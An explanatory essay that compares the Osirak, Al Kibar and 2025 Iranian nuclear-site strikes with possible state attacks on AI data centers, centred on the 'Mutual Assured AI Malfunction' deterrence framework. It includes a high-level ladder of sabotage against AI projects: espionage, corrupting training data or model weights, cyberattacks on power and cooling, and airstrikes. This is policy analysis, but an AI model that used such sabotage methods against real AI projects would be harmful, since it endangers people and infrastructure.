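# Strikes on isolated nuclear facilities as precedents for attacking AI compute

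## The strikes, and why they are compared with attacks on AI data centers

Israel bombed a nuclear reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed uranium enrichment plants in Iran. Each time, a government attacked a rival's nuclear facility before the rival had a nuclear weapon. Some writers on AI strategy now compare these strikes to a possible future attack by one state on the data centers where another is training advanced AI. Data centers are the obvious target because AI compute, meaning the specialized chips that train and run AI systems and the buildings that house them, is concentrated at a few very large sites. According to Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare*, a training cluster can hold more than 100,000 graphics processors, and a single training run could soon draw up to a gigawatt of electricity, enough for a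 city.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recommends building AI data centers in remote areas, so that an attack on one would not endanger a city. (Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.) The paper calls this principle city avoidance and takes it from the Cold War, when the superpowers put missile silos and command posts far from large populations.

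The same feature might make the attack easier to order. Before a strike, planners estimate the civilian deaths, injuries and contamination it would cause, and a high estimate is a reason to hold back. That reason is weaker when the target is in a desert. Attacks on data centers provide almost no evidence on this point. Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026, as Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* recounts, but this was during a war that had begun the day before. The nuclear strikes are a closer match because the attackers wanted to stop a program.

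### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

City avoidance is one part of a larger scheme that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose for superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that built and controlled superintelligence might dominate every other state, perhaps even neutralizing their nuclear weapons, while a state that lost control of it would endanger everyone. Because either outcome would threaten rival states, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect them to sabotage any project that seems to be heading toward superintelligence. If every government knows this, governments may not try for dominance because the attempt looks futile. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

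The sabotage comes in steps of rising severity:

1. Intelligence agencies spy on the developer's communications, staff devices and facilities.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly damage the work. They might corrupt the training data or the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine how the system behaves), or make chips fail more often than they should. The authors compare this to Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's enrichment program.
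3. Hackers openly attack the data center's cooling or a nearby power plant, or delete code.
4. Armed forces physically attack the data center or its power supply.
5. The conflict spreads to many data centers at once, or to threats against assets that have nothing to do with AI.

The paper therefore treats physical strikes as a late option and calls them "likely unnecessary". It recommends that states build up their means of cyberattack so that none needs to use missiles. Training runs are unpredictable even when nothing is wrong with them, so sabotage can go unnoticed, and a hidden attack does less diplomatic damage than a bombing. City avoidance is a precaution in case a state launches a physical strike anyway.

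They also acknowledge that a remote site can be exposed. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a Manhattan Project to build advanced AI. Hendrycks and colleagues picture such a project as a compound in the American desert, and warn that satellites would easily observe it and a rival could attack it first. They oppose the project because its purpose is a monopoly on power, but a large data center that followed their siting advice would look much the same from orbit.

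*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends remote siting to limit the harm to people from an attack, not to protect the chips. MAIM requires each side's projects to stay visible and vulnerable so that the threat to the chips remains credible. The paper also advises against burying or fortifying data centers, because a rival could read this as preparation for a bid for dominance. But a government may be more willing to carry out a credible threat if doing so would harm few people.

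### The comparison with Iran

MAIM's name suggests a comparison with nuclear deterrence, but critics such as Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, have argued that the two work differently. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, largely accept this. Nuclear deterrence relies on the victim of an attack retaliating. Under MAIM, a state sabotages a rival's project before any attack, once it sees the project as an imminent threat, and it need not reveal that it was responsible. In September 2025, three months after the bombing of Iran, they called this approach "analogous to the ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts".

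Hendrycks and Khoja make the comparison in only a single clause, but it changes which history is relevant. The strikes on Iraq, Syria and Iran offer some evidence of what happens after an attack on a weapons program, while the Cold War standoff offers little because the superpowers never exchanged nuclear strikes. Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to hold off destabilizing AI projects "for some years", until states can verify one another's conduct, so a central question is how long the past strikes delayed the programs they targeted.

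Hendrycks and Khoja use the word "preemption," but whether it fits is disputed. In strategic usage, a preemptive strike answers an attack that is about to come, while a preventive strike stops a rival from gaining a future capability when no attack by that rival is imminent. The nuclear strikes fit the second description better, although the governments that ordered them spoke of self-defense. The Lieber Institute's *Israel's Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* traces Israel's attack of June 2025 to the so-called Begin Doctrine, named for the prime minister of 1981, under which Israel claims a right to keep regional adversaries from acquiring nuclear weapons at all. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly broaden the meaning of imminence, arguing that sole possession of superintelligence would itself be an imminent threat, whatever its owner promised to do with it. A reader who rejects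 that argument will see a strike on an AI project as preventive war.

They acknowledge that poor intelligence about a rival's progress could lead a state to attack too early, and that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer outright war to falling behind. They attribute these risks to the race for superintelligence and argue that MAIM's inspections and agreed thresholds would reduce them.

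### The earlier dispute over Osirak

The Iraqi reactor, known as Osirak, had entered the AI debate two years before. In 2023 *TIME* published Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects sufficiently powerful AI to kill everyone, wanted governments to shut down all large computing clusters under a multinational agreement. If a country outside the agreement built one, he wrote, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

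Some readers thought he was proposing nuclear strikes. He replied that he meant conventional strikes, carried out even at some risk of nuclear retaliation. He conceded that most agreements bind only the states that sign them, and that bombing a non-signatory would be extraordinary. But he cited the raid on Osirak as one precedent, and said that without it Iraq might well have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990.

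One commenter thought Israel had been right to bomb Iraq's reactor but did not consider the raid a precedent, because no treaty had authorized it and international law did not permit it. The UN Security Council took the same view of the law in its resolution of 19 June 1981, which condemned the raid as a "clear violation" of the UN Charter. *Israel's Air Strike Upon the Iraqi Nuclear Reactor*, a later legal note, quotes the resolution and then questions it. Another participant pointed out that nobody had bombed India, Pakistan or Israel for staying outside the nuclear nonproliferation treaty and building weapons.

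The two sides were partly arguing about different questions. One was whether the raid legally justifies later raids. Yudkowsky's remark about Kuwait is instead a claim about what Iraq would have built if Israel had not attacked the reactor, and the raid could have worked even if it was unlawful.

By 2026 the idea of attacking AI data centers had reached a mainstream Washington think tank, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). Its *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) examines how AI of human-level ability across a wide variety of tasks could affect competition between the United States and China. The lead author, Jacob Stokes, discussed what a state that was behind might do. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* reported that he placed missiles and bombs last, after cyber sabotage, as the most dangerous option and the most likely to escalate. *Military strikes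 on China's data centers*, in the Chinese state-run Global Times, called such talk a fantasy of force and noted that both countries have nuclear weapons.

### What the attackers were trying to stop

A bomb needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and the strikes hit facilities for both.

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain the chain reaction in a weapon. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. An enrichment plant turns the uranium into a gas and spins it in centrifuges, which push the slightly heavier uranium-238 outward, so that operators can draw off gas with slightly more uranium-235. Each centrifuge enriches the gas very little, so plants link thousands of them. Power reactors typically use uranium with 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, and weapons use about 90 percent, but reactor fuel is closer to weapons grade than these percentages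 suggest. For each atom of uranium-235, natural uranium contains about 138 other uranium atoms, uranium enriched to 4 percent contains 24, and uranium enriched to 90 percent contains about one-ninth of an atom. Most of the uranium-238 has been removed by the time the uranium can fuel a power station, which is why outsiders worry about plants that make only reactor fuel.

The other route uses a reactor. Some of the uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and becomes plutonium-239. Technicians later remove the fuel, dissolve it and separate the plutonium chemically, a process called reprocessing. A state on this route needs a reactor, time to run it, and a reprocessing plant.

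The expected civilian harm from bombing a reactor depends on when it is bombed as well as where it is. For an attacker, the decisive date is fuel loading, when operators place nuclear fuel in the reactor. Fresh uranium fuel is only weakly radioactive. Once the reactor has run, the fuel contains intensely radioactive products such as iodine-131 and cesium-137, and bombing the building can spread them far downwind. An enrichment plant has no comparable date. Its uranium gas reacts with moist air to form a corrosive acid, which is dangerous to people at the site but much less so at a distance.

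Outsiders learn about such facilities partly through safeguards, the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. The nonproliferation treaty requires members without nuclear weapons to accept these safeguards. JURIST's *The Non-Proliferation Regime in Peril* (2025) argues that it is especially troubling for Israel, which never joined the treaty, to attack a state that did. Some targets were more open than others. The legal scholar Chachko, quoted in Opinio Juris' *Why Al-Kibar Does Not Contribute to Pre-Emptive Self-Defence* (2018), contrasts Syria's secret military reactor at Al Kibar with Osirak, which Iraq had declared and built with French help. She thinks Israel could more plausibly claim that striking Al Kibar was its last chance to stop an existential threat.

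### The sites

The distances below are approximate straight lines from each site to the center of the nearest sizable city.

| Date | Attacker | Site | Type | Nearest city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 June 1981 | Israel | Osirak, Iraq | Reactor, not yet operating | Baghdad, 18 km |
| 6 September 2007 | Israel | Al Kibar, Syria | Undeclared reactor, not yet operating | Deir ez-Zor, 50 km |
| 13 and 22 June 2025 | Israel, then the United States | Natanz, Iran | Enrichment plant, partly underground | Kashan, 40 km |
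| 13 and 22 June 2025 | Israel, then the United States | Isfahan, Iran | Uranium conversion and research complex | Isfahan, 15 km |
| 22 June 2025 | United States | Fordow, Iran | Enrichment plant inside a mountain | Qom, 30 km |

Israel also hit other Iranian nuclear sites that June, among them an unfinished reactor near Arak.

Some of these sites were less isolated than others. Osirak stood just outside a capital of several million people, and Isfahan's complex lies at the edge of one of Iran's largest cities. When Chachko calls Osirak "distant," she means distant from Israel, which is relevant to whether Iraq threatened Israel but not to who lived downwind. A site's depth is also separate from its isolation. The mountain over Fordow protects the machines from bombs, but people in Qom are protected by being 30 kilometers away.

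So a site does not have to be isolated to be struck. It is harder to say whether isolation makes a strike more likely, because every site in the table was attacked, and a comparison would also need sites that governments considered bombing but did not.

### The links to test

The expected death toll from a possible attack on a data center is *q* × (*h* + *w*), where *q* is the chance that a rival attacks, *h* is the number of civilians the strike itself would kill, and *w* is the average number of deaths from whatever the strike sets off, including a possible war. Building data centers away from cities lowers *h*, but the practice is disputed because it might also raise *q*.

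Suppose, with invented numbers, that moving a data center cuts *h*, the deaths from a strike itself, from 1,000 to 10, but raises *q*, the chance of a strike, from 2 to 3 percent. If nothing follows the strike, the move cuts the expected toll from 20 deaths to fewer than one and is clearly right. Now suppose a strike carries a one-in-twenty chance of a war that kills a million people, so that *w*, the expected deaths from war after a strike, is 50,000. The move then raises the expected toll from 1,020 to about 1,500. Even a rise in *q* from 2 to 2.04 percent would cancel the move's benefit.

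The nuclear record can inform each part of this. On the link from site to decision, it can help show how far *q* depends on *h*, meaning whether a target's location and the civilian harm planners foresaw changed their choice to attack, or only the hour and the weapon. It can also help explain why some governments retaliated and others stayed quiet, which bears on *w*, the link from strike to response.

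An attacker hopes to cause program delay, the extra time a program needs to reach a stated goal compared with no strike. Estimates of this delay are open to argument because no one can observe what would have happened without the strike. The delay can even be negative, meaning that the strike speeds the program up. A government whose reactor has just been bombed may decide that it needs a weapon after all, and put more people and money into building one where inspectors cannot see it.

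## How the fear of fallout affected the timing of the Osirak raid

On the afternoon of 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s flew low across Jordan and Saudi Arabia and bombed the larger of two French-supplied reactors at Tuwaitha, Iraq's nuclear research center. The attack lasted less than two minutes and destroyed the reactor, which had never run. Baghdad was less than 20 kilometers away, so Israel could not have relied on distance to keep civilian deaths low.

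Israel's government explained the raid the next day in a statement preserved as the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 8 June 1981 from the Permanent Representative of Israel* (1981). Its intelligence sources had given two possible start dates for the reactor, the beginning of July and the beginning of September. The ministers wrote that bombing the reactor once it was "hot" would send lethal fallout over Baghdad and hurt tens of thousands of people. No Israeli government could contemplate such an attack, they argued, so a government that waited would have had to let Iraq build atomic bombs.

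The ministers also explained that the planners picked a Sunday because they expected the 100 to 150 foreign experts who worked at the reactor to be away on the Christian day of rest. They said, wrongly, that no foreign expert had been hurt. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer, according to Shafaq News' *Israeli Attack on Iraq's Osirak 1981* (2021), which reprints a briefing by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. Most of the foreigners did have the day off. *Recap of Israel's Attack on Iraq's Nuclear Reactor, June 7, 1981* (Kroeger, 1981) describes one of them on a café terrace three minutes' jog from the dome.

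Sunday was an ordinary working day for Iraqis, whose day of rest was Friday. Bombing on a Sunday therefore mainly protected French and Italian citizens, whose governments Israel was still asking to abandon the project. The bombs fell at about half past five, which may have spared some Iraqi staff.

### A deadline set by the reactor

Fuel had been at Tuwaitha for a year by the time of the raid. Sigvard Eklund, the head of the IAEA, said at the UN Security Council's *2288th Meeting* (1981) that a first delivery containing about 12 kilograms of uranium had arrived in June 1980 and that inspectors had last checked it in January 1981. An older, Soviet-built reactor had been running at the same center since 1967. On Israel's account, Osirak was safe to bomb because it had not itself started running.

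The high estimate of civilian harm applied to a later attack, when the reactor would be running, so it was a reason to attack soon rather than hold back. A government that is willing to bomb an idle reactor but not a running one loses its chance on the day the reactor starts. If it doesn't know the day, it has to plan for the earliest plausible one. Israel struck about three weeks before the first of the two start dates it considered possible and almost three months before the second.

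The start-up deadline also fell well before Iraq could have had a weapon. Warren Donnelly, a nuclear specialist at the Congressional Research Service, estimated the time needed in a report reprinted in the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *The Israeli Air Strike* (1981). Iraq might have had one sophisticated weapon within two years of start-up if it ran the reactor only to make plutonium, had every other part of a bomb ready and escaped detection. If it used the reactor for ordinary research, producing the plutonium alone might have taken 10 to 30 years. Iraq could in theory have made a weapon sooner from the highly enriched fresh fuel, but Donnelly thought the assumptions behind this implausible. By his figures, striking before start-up gave up about two years, and probably more, in which diplomacy might have worked.

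The fullest contemporary account of the decision is *Israeli Strike on Iraqi Nuclear Facility* (Lewis, 1981), a cable that Samuel Lewis, the American ambassador in Tel Aviv, sent two days after the raid. Lewis reminded Washington of earlier talks with Israel that the new Reagan administration seemed not to know about. On 17 July 1980, Prime Minister Menachem Begin had asked him to send President Carter a personal appeal to stop further uranium shipments to Iraq. Lewis warned at the time that Israel might act within six months. In August he brought Begin a reassuring reply, and Begin answered that Israel did not intend to rely on promises.

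The United States pressed France and Italy, which was supplying laboratories. *Diplomatic Background to Israeli Raid on Iraq's Nuclear Reactor* (Feith, 1981), a memorandum drafted for President Reagan, describes this pressure as "not effective". Lewis briefed Begin again on 17 December and asked for authority to do so every two or three months, but neither side raised the matter at that level again before the raid half a year later. American officials later complained that Israel had not exhausted its diplomatic options. Their complaint had some merit, but Washington had also let the talks lapse.

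France was better placed than either government to move the deadline. Lewis understood that the reactor was essentially ready to run once more fuel elements arrived and technicians installed them, so France could have postponed the start by delaying the shipment. François Mitterrand won the French presidency in May 1981. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, describes him as more pro-Israel than earlier French leaders and more committed to tightening nuclear exports. Israel bombed the reactor within a month of his election, so nobody can know whether he would have held back the fuel.

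### The danger to Baghdad

Israel's argument for striking quickly depends on how bad the fallout would have been. In a second report for Congress, Donnelly concluded that bombing the running reactor with conventional weapons would be "most unlikely" to cause lethal exposures in Baghdad.

He began with the fission products, the radioactive fragments left when uranium atoms split. The core would hold the most, about 2.4 kilograms, just before a refueling. He then chose assumptions to exaggerate the danger. The bomb would hit the core from directly above and vaporize it. The heat would lift half the fission products, 1.2 kilograms, into a cloud. The wind would blow toward Baghdad, and half the fission products in the cloud, 600 grams, would fall evenly over a city 10 kilometers across. This comes to about 8 micrograms per square meter.

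To convert the micrograms into a dose, Donnelly treated the fission products as if they were radium, which he called a substantial simplification. On that basis, the ground would give a person about 8 microroentgens an hour. A dose of about 500 roentgens kills half the people who receive it, and someone would have to stand there for more than 60 million hours, or 7,000 years, to receive that much.

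That figure greatly understates the danger. Fission products fresh from a reactor decay much faster than radium, and a day after shutdown each gram gives off thousands of times more gamma radiation than a gram of radium. Donnelly also counted only the radiation from a single square meter of ground. By a rough calculation, correcting both errors cuts 7,000 years of exposure to a couple of months in the open at the initial rate. The rate would fall quickly, and buildings would shield people, so mass deaths from radiation sickness would still be unlikely. But in this extreme case Baghdad would have faced serious contamination and probably an evacuation.

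Donnelly's conclusion is better supported by his doubts about the extreme case. He considered a direct hit on the core improbable. The core held 744 fuel plates, mostly aluminum, and a chemical explosive would probably not release enough heat to vaporize them or to lift a cloud high enough to carry the material to Baghdad. He expected a successful bombing to scatter pieces of fuel inside the building and perhaps for several hundred feet around it, where a few workers might receive high doses. A near miss could drain the cooling pool and let the fuel overheat, releasing radioactive iodine and xenon. He thought this would happen slowly and pose no noticeable risk to Baghdad, although he left open whether people who swallowed small amounts of fallout might develop cancer years later.

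Israel's claim about tens of thousands of casualties therefore looks much too high, unless it meant cancers over a lifetime in the worst weather. But Donnelly published his estimate after the raid, so it can't show what the planners believed beforehand. They may have feared the political consequences of contaminating an Arab capital even if few people died. The reactor's condition was also hard to judge from outside. The Wilson Center's *A Lesson from the 1981 Raid on Osirak* recounts that some American officials didn't know whether the reactor was already running, and rushed to find out after the bombing whether it was leaking.

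Lewis had no doubt that Rafael Eitan, the military chief of staff, and Ariel Sharon, then a minister, had been pressing Begin to act since December. In his account, they argued that diplomacy was failing and that the danger of fallout would soon rule out an attack. This was the ambassador's inference, as he was not in the room. If he was right, the advocates of an early raid had good reason to describe the fallout at its worst, because an inflated estimate of civilian harm, which would ordinarily discourage an attack, would have helped them bring this one forward.

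### Other explanations for the date

Israel had tried other methods first. In April 1979 its agents blew up reactor parts awaiting shipment at La Seyne-sur-Mer, France. According to Fields in *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*, the explosion damaged the core without destroying it, and France and Iraq continued the project. Reiter adds that Israeli agents may have murdered an Egyptian and two Iraqi engineers who worked for the program. The failure of sabotage helps explain why Israel turned to bombing, but not why it waited two years and then chose June.

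On 29 September 1980, a week into the Iran-Iraq war, the American embassy in Tel Aviv reported signs that Israel was tempted to bomb the Osirak reactor under cover of the fighting. Iranian jets hit the reactor site at Tuwaitha the next day. They damaged only secondary buildings, according to a CIA report that Fields quotes, but they frightened away the French and Italian technicians for several months. Lewis concluded that Israel had planned its own strike, shelved it when Iran attacked first, and revived it after the technicians returned in early 1981 and the reactor was again heading for start-up.

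In the autumn and winter of 1980, the expected civilian harm was about as low as it could be. The reactor was not running, most of the foreigners had gone, and the Iran-Iraq war could have concealed who was responsible for an attack. Israel still did not strike, so low expected harm was not enough to trigger an attack. Israel revived the plan only when the reactor was again close to starting up, which suggests that Begin was reacting to the prospect of losing a low-casualty option. This inference depends on Lewis's reading of Israeli intentions, and he had no access to the deliberations, but Begin's public remarks fit it. He said on 8 June 1981 that the government had decided on the attack many months earlier, that hindrances had delayed it, and that further waiting would have missed the right moment.

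The raid also came three weeks before the parliamentary election of 30 June, which Begin's Likud party won. Lewis wrote that electoral considerations "were not totally absent". The election could have affected the timing because the raid might win votes, or because Begin could not be sure that a successor would order it if he lost. A cable from the State Department (1981) records that on the evening of 7 June, Israel's chief of military intelligence told American attachés that Israel did not plan to announce the strike at that time. This counts against the vote-winning motive, since a government bombing for votes would want voters to know, but it does not refute it, because Israel announced the strike the next day.

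Lewis gave more weight to Syria, which had moved anti-aircraft missiles into Lebanon. He thought Begin may have chosen that weekend to show the Syrians what would happen if they did not withdraw them. Syria and the election could both have affected the choice between early June and, say, late August, especially if the reactor was really going to start in September. They are weaker explanations for why the plan was put on hold in the autumn of 1980 and revived in 1981. Lewis accepted that the window for a strike was very narrow if one shared Begin's premise that an Iraqi nuclear capability within one to three years was an unacceptable risk.

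### Condemnation without punishment

Many American officials expected the raid to set off a wider conflict. Embassies in the region warned of Arab retaliation, some officials recalled that the 1967 war had begun with an Israeli air attack, and Reagan wrote in his diary that he believed Armageddon was near. The fear passed quickly, and Iraq did not strike back.

Iraq had been at war with Iran for nine months and had little to spare for a second enemy, especially one with which it shared no border. Saddam Hussein also saw some advantage in the attack, which won Iraq widespread sympathy and brought almost universal condemnation of Israel, according to the briefing reprinted by Shafaq News. The deaths that followed the raid, *w* in the previous section, were close to zero because of Iraq's war with Iran, and the reactor's location had nothing to do with it. The American reports of September 1980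 suggest that Israel had noticed the opportunity the war offered.

Iraq and the United States negotiated the text that the UN Security Council adopted on 19 June as Resolution 487. The resolution condemned the raid and called for Iraq to receive redress and for Israel to open its nuclear facilities to IAEA safeguards. It contained no sanctions, in line with American policy. On 12 June Reagan had approved a plan, summarized in Stoessel (1981), *U.S. Strategy for UN Security Council Meeting on the Israeli Raid*, to condemn Israel harshly but "draw the line on punishment".

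Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger favored a punitive response, and his department's options included cutting economic aid and halting arms sales, according to the Israeli Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Telegram from Washington Embassy to Foreign Office* (1981). The administration instead suspended the delivery of four F-16s, because American law allowed Israel to use such aircraft only for legitimate self-defense. Walter Stoessel, the acting secretary of state, told the Senate that deliveries of other military supplies were continuing. The F-16 deliveries resumed within months, and the administration avoided ruling on whether Israel had broken the law.

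Iraq had joined the nonproliferation treaty and accepted IAEA inspections, and Eklund told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no violation. He concluded that Israel had attacked the safeguards system as well as a reactor. The agency's board condemned the raid on 12 June, and in September its general conference suspended technical assistance to Israel. A year later the conference rejected the credentials of Israel's delegation. The American delegation walked out, and the United States did not resume full participation until February 1983, as the Wilson Center's *The Israeli Raid Against the Iraqi Reactor* recounts.

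The CIA (1981) judged on 1 July that the raid had also badly damaged Washington's ability to bring Arabs and Israelis to the bargaining table. The penalties for Israel were mild and mostly temporary. According to the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*, people soon came to see the raid as proof that a state could stop a suspected weapons program by force without suffering for it. That view depends partly on the belief that the raid stopped Iraq's weapons program, but historians of Iraq's later weapons work dispute this.

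### The Begin Doctrine

The Begin Doctrine goes back to the Israeli government's promise, near the end of the UN Security Council letter of 8 June, to stop any enemy, not only Iraq, from developing weapons of mass destruction for use against Israelis. The promise has no exception for targets near cities and does not require an attack to be imminent.

It is hard to reconcile with the claim, in the same statement, that no Israeli government could bomb a running reactor near Baghdad. If diplomacy and sabotage fail, a government that means both must attack an enemy reactor near a city before it starts running. Each new reactor then brings a new deadline, and the attacker must judge the builder's intentions on thin evidence, because the plutonium that would settle the question does not yet exist.

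Supporters of the raid treat the start-up deadline as evidence that Israel acted at the last possible moment. The political scientist Scott Silverstone, whose work the Modern War Institute applies to Osirak, would ask instead whether Israel still had nonmilitary ways to manage the threat. By that test the raid was preventive. After start-up, Israel could no longer have bombed the reactor without fear of fallout, but France would still have controlled the fuel supply, and French technicians and IAEA inspectors would still have had access to the site.

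## Why the Al Kibar raid drew no retaliation

Early on 6 September 2007, Israeli jets bombed Al Kibar, a plain-looking building in a desert canyon near the Euphrates in eastern Syria. It housed a nuclear reactor that Syria had never declared. Tension over troop buildups along the Golan Heights had been rising for months. The journalist Seymour Hersh, quoted by the Foreign Policy Association, called the raid "by almost any definition, an act of war". Syria did not strike back, and Israel did not admit to the raid until 2018.

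Al Kibar's isolation is only one possible reason for Syria's restraint. The reactor was about 50 kilometers from Deir ez-Zor, farther from a sizable city than any of the Iraqi or Iranian targets. But Syria had also kept the reactor secret, its armed forces were much weaker than Israel's, and few people seem to have died. Any of these other factors could have led President Bashar al-Assad not to retaliate.

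### A reactor disguised as an ordinary building

For years, American intelligence agencies watched North Korean nuclear experts meet senior Syrian officials without knowing why. The *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (24 April 2008) describes how the agencies found the site. Reports in 2005 pointed to eastern Syria, and a search of satellite images turned up a large unidentified structure near the river. The images showed no sign of the power supply, ventilation or cooling that a reactor needs. In the spring of 2007, the agencies obtained dozens of photographs taken on the ground, some inside the building during construction. Analysts matched the windows, doors and ducts in the photographs to the satellite images.

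The photographs showed a steel-lined concrete vessel with vertical tubes for control rods and refueling, arranged much as in North Korea's plutonium reactor at Yongbyon. Syria later added thin walls and a false roof to disguise the building's outline. In this type of reactor, graphite slows the neutrons enough for natural uranium to sustain a chain reaction, so the owner does not need an enrichment plant. The IAEA later estimated the reactor's heat output at 25 megawatts or more. By a rough calculation, a 25-megawatt reactor running three-quarters of the time would make about 6 kilograms of plutonium a year, roughly the amount in the Nagasaki bomb.

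U.S. intelligence agencies told President George W. Bush that Syria intended the plutonium for weapons, but they had only "low" confidence in this judgment. They were certain that the building was a reactor and inferred its purpose by elimination, since it had no power lines to carry electricity away and was poorly suited to research. They lacked evidence of the rest of a weapons program. According to the Arms Control Association's *Israel's Airstrike on Syria's Reactor*, the CIA had not found a plant to make the fuel or one to extract the plutonium.

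IAEA inspectors reached the site in June 2008, months after Syria had leveled it. Syria told them the building had been a missile facility and the area lacked the electricity to run a reactor. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) explains why the agency did not believe this. Buried high-voltage equipment might have met a reactor's electrical needs. The pumps at the river could cool a 25-megawatt reactor, and a pipe had run from the building back to the river. Syria said the pumps supplied a civilian water-treatment plant 5 kilometers away, but it connected them to that plant only after the raid. Inspectors also found particles of processed uranium. Syria said these came from Israeli missiles, but the agency considered that improbable given the particles' shape and distribution.

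The agency concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor. It listed the area's low population density among the features that made the site suitable for one. Planners normally look for sparsely populated ground for reactors, so a remote location is weak evidence that a reactor has a military purpose.

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government opened the suspected sites to inspectors. By September 2026 the IAEA had confirmed the reactor and identified a fuel plant, a fuel store and a location meant for "planned reprocessing activities", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026). These findings provide much of the evidence the CIA had lacked, but they do not show who would have received the plutonium. Robert Kelley, a former director of IAEA inspections, still sees no evidence of a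 Syrian weapons program. In Arab News' *Syria no longer under UN nuclear watchdog probe*, he suggests that Syria may have been producing plutonium for North Korea. American officials considered that theory in 2008 and judged that North Korea was helping for cash. Plans to reprocess fuel in Syria fit their view slightly better, although Syria could have extracted the plutonium and shipped it abroad.

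### Why Israel bombed the reactor and the United States did not

In May 2007 Meir Dagan, the head of Israel's Mossad intelligence service, took the evidence to the White House. Elliott Abrams, who was Bush's deputy national security adviser for the Middle East, recalls in *Bombing the Syrian Reactor* (2013) that the reactor was then a few months from being "hot".

Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked Bush to bomb the reactor. Vice President Dick Cheney favored an American strike, while Defense Secretary Robert Gates and Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice recall in their memoirs that they argued for diplomacy first. Bush writes in his memoir, *Decision Points*, that he could not justify attacking a sovereign country unless his intelligence agencies would say that it had a weapons program. They would not, because they had low confidence that Syria had one. Mosaic's *Lessons for the U.S. from Israel's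 2007 Bombing of the Syrian Nuclear Reactor* (2018) recounts that Bush told Olmert he would press Assad diplomatically to give up the program. American officials had considered combining diplomacy with a threat of force until Syria dismantled or permanently disabled the reactor.

The false intelligence about Iraq's weapons influenced the decision. The Brookings Institution's *Lessons of the Syrian Reactor* (2013) argues that the administration had distorted intelligence to justify the Iraq War, and that the agencies were then unwilling to support another major operation based mainly on intelligence. The journalist Bob Woodward portrayed Cheney as having failed to learn from Iraq. In *The Right Call on the Syrian Threat* (2011), Abrams, Cohen and Edelman, who had all taken part in the deliberations, rejected that account as revisionist.

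Israel attacked the reactor and the United States did not, because the two governments saw the threat differently. Israel considered a Syrian nuclear capability a danger to its existence. The disagreement in Washington was not about civilian harm, since the reactor was remote and unfueled and a strike by either country would have endangered few civilians.

Israel also had less time to wait. Syria finished the cooling pipeline and pump house in early August 2007. American analysts expected weeks or months of testing, but from then on they had to assume that the reactor could start at any time. As at Osirak, Israel had to strike before the reactor was loaded with fuel.

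Israeli officials have since said they feared contaminating the Euphrates if they waited until the reactor was running. The reactor was designed to draw cooling water from the river and return it. Graphite and uranium metal can burn, so bombing a running reactor might have started a fire and spread fission products into the water as well as the air. Deir ez-Zor lies downstream, and beyond it the river flows into Iraq, so 50 kilometers of desert would have given little protection. The danger is plausible, but nobody seems to have published an estimate like Donnelly's for Baghdad, and the American officials did not mention the danger at the 2008 briefing.

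Some disputes among Israel's leaders continued despite the deadline. Olmert suspected his defense minister, Ehud Barak, of hoping that an inquiry into the 2006 Lebanon war would force Olmert out and leave Barak to oversee the strike. Barak replied that Olmert was set on attacking and cared little about the details. Yaakov Katz reports both versions in *Shadow Strike*, which the Hudson Institute's *Red Light, Green Light* reviews.

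The US government maintains that Israel neither asked for approval nor received it. Gates thought Bush had in effect approved the strike by not telling Olmert to stop. According to a former White House official whose account appears in Daily Alert, Bush then told his staff to drop the diplomatic plans and keep "absolute silence" so that Israel could proceed, which supports Gates's view.

### How silence made it easier for Assad to do nothing

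Begin announced the Osirak raid the day after it happened, but Israel said nothing after bombing Al Kibar in 2007. Assad knew who had bombed him, so the silence was meant to limit what other people knew.

A leader whose reactor is bombed may retaliate for revenge, to deter another attack, or because his generals, allies and citizens have seen him humiliated and expect a response. If neither side acknowledges the strike, fewer people know enough to demand one. For Assad, retaliating would also have drawn attention to what Israel had hit. Syria had violated its safeguards agreement by building the reactor in secret, and admitting this would have invited inspections and possibly sanctions.

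Israel planned the raid to avoid retaliation. Its intelligence services consulted psychologists and psychoanalysts to predict how Assad would respond to a bombing, according to the Jewish Journal's *Shadow Strike is potent history and potential playbook*, a review of Katz's book. Planners considered a ground assault and a large air attack, but Israel carried out a small, quick raid with at least four aircraft, which Syria could more easily pass off as a minor border violation.

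Syria played down the raid. Its state news agency announced that air defenses had driven off Israeli planes, which had dropped munitions over deserted land without hurting anyone. On 1 October Assad told the BBC that the target had been an unused military building. On 10 October Syria blew up what remained of the reactor building, and by the end of the month it had buried the debris, doing much of the work at night or under tarpaulins.

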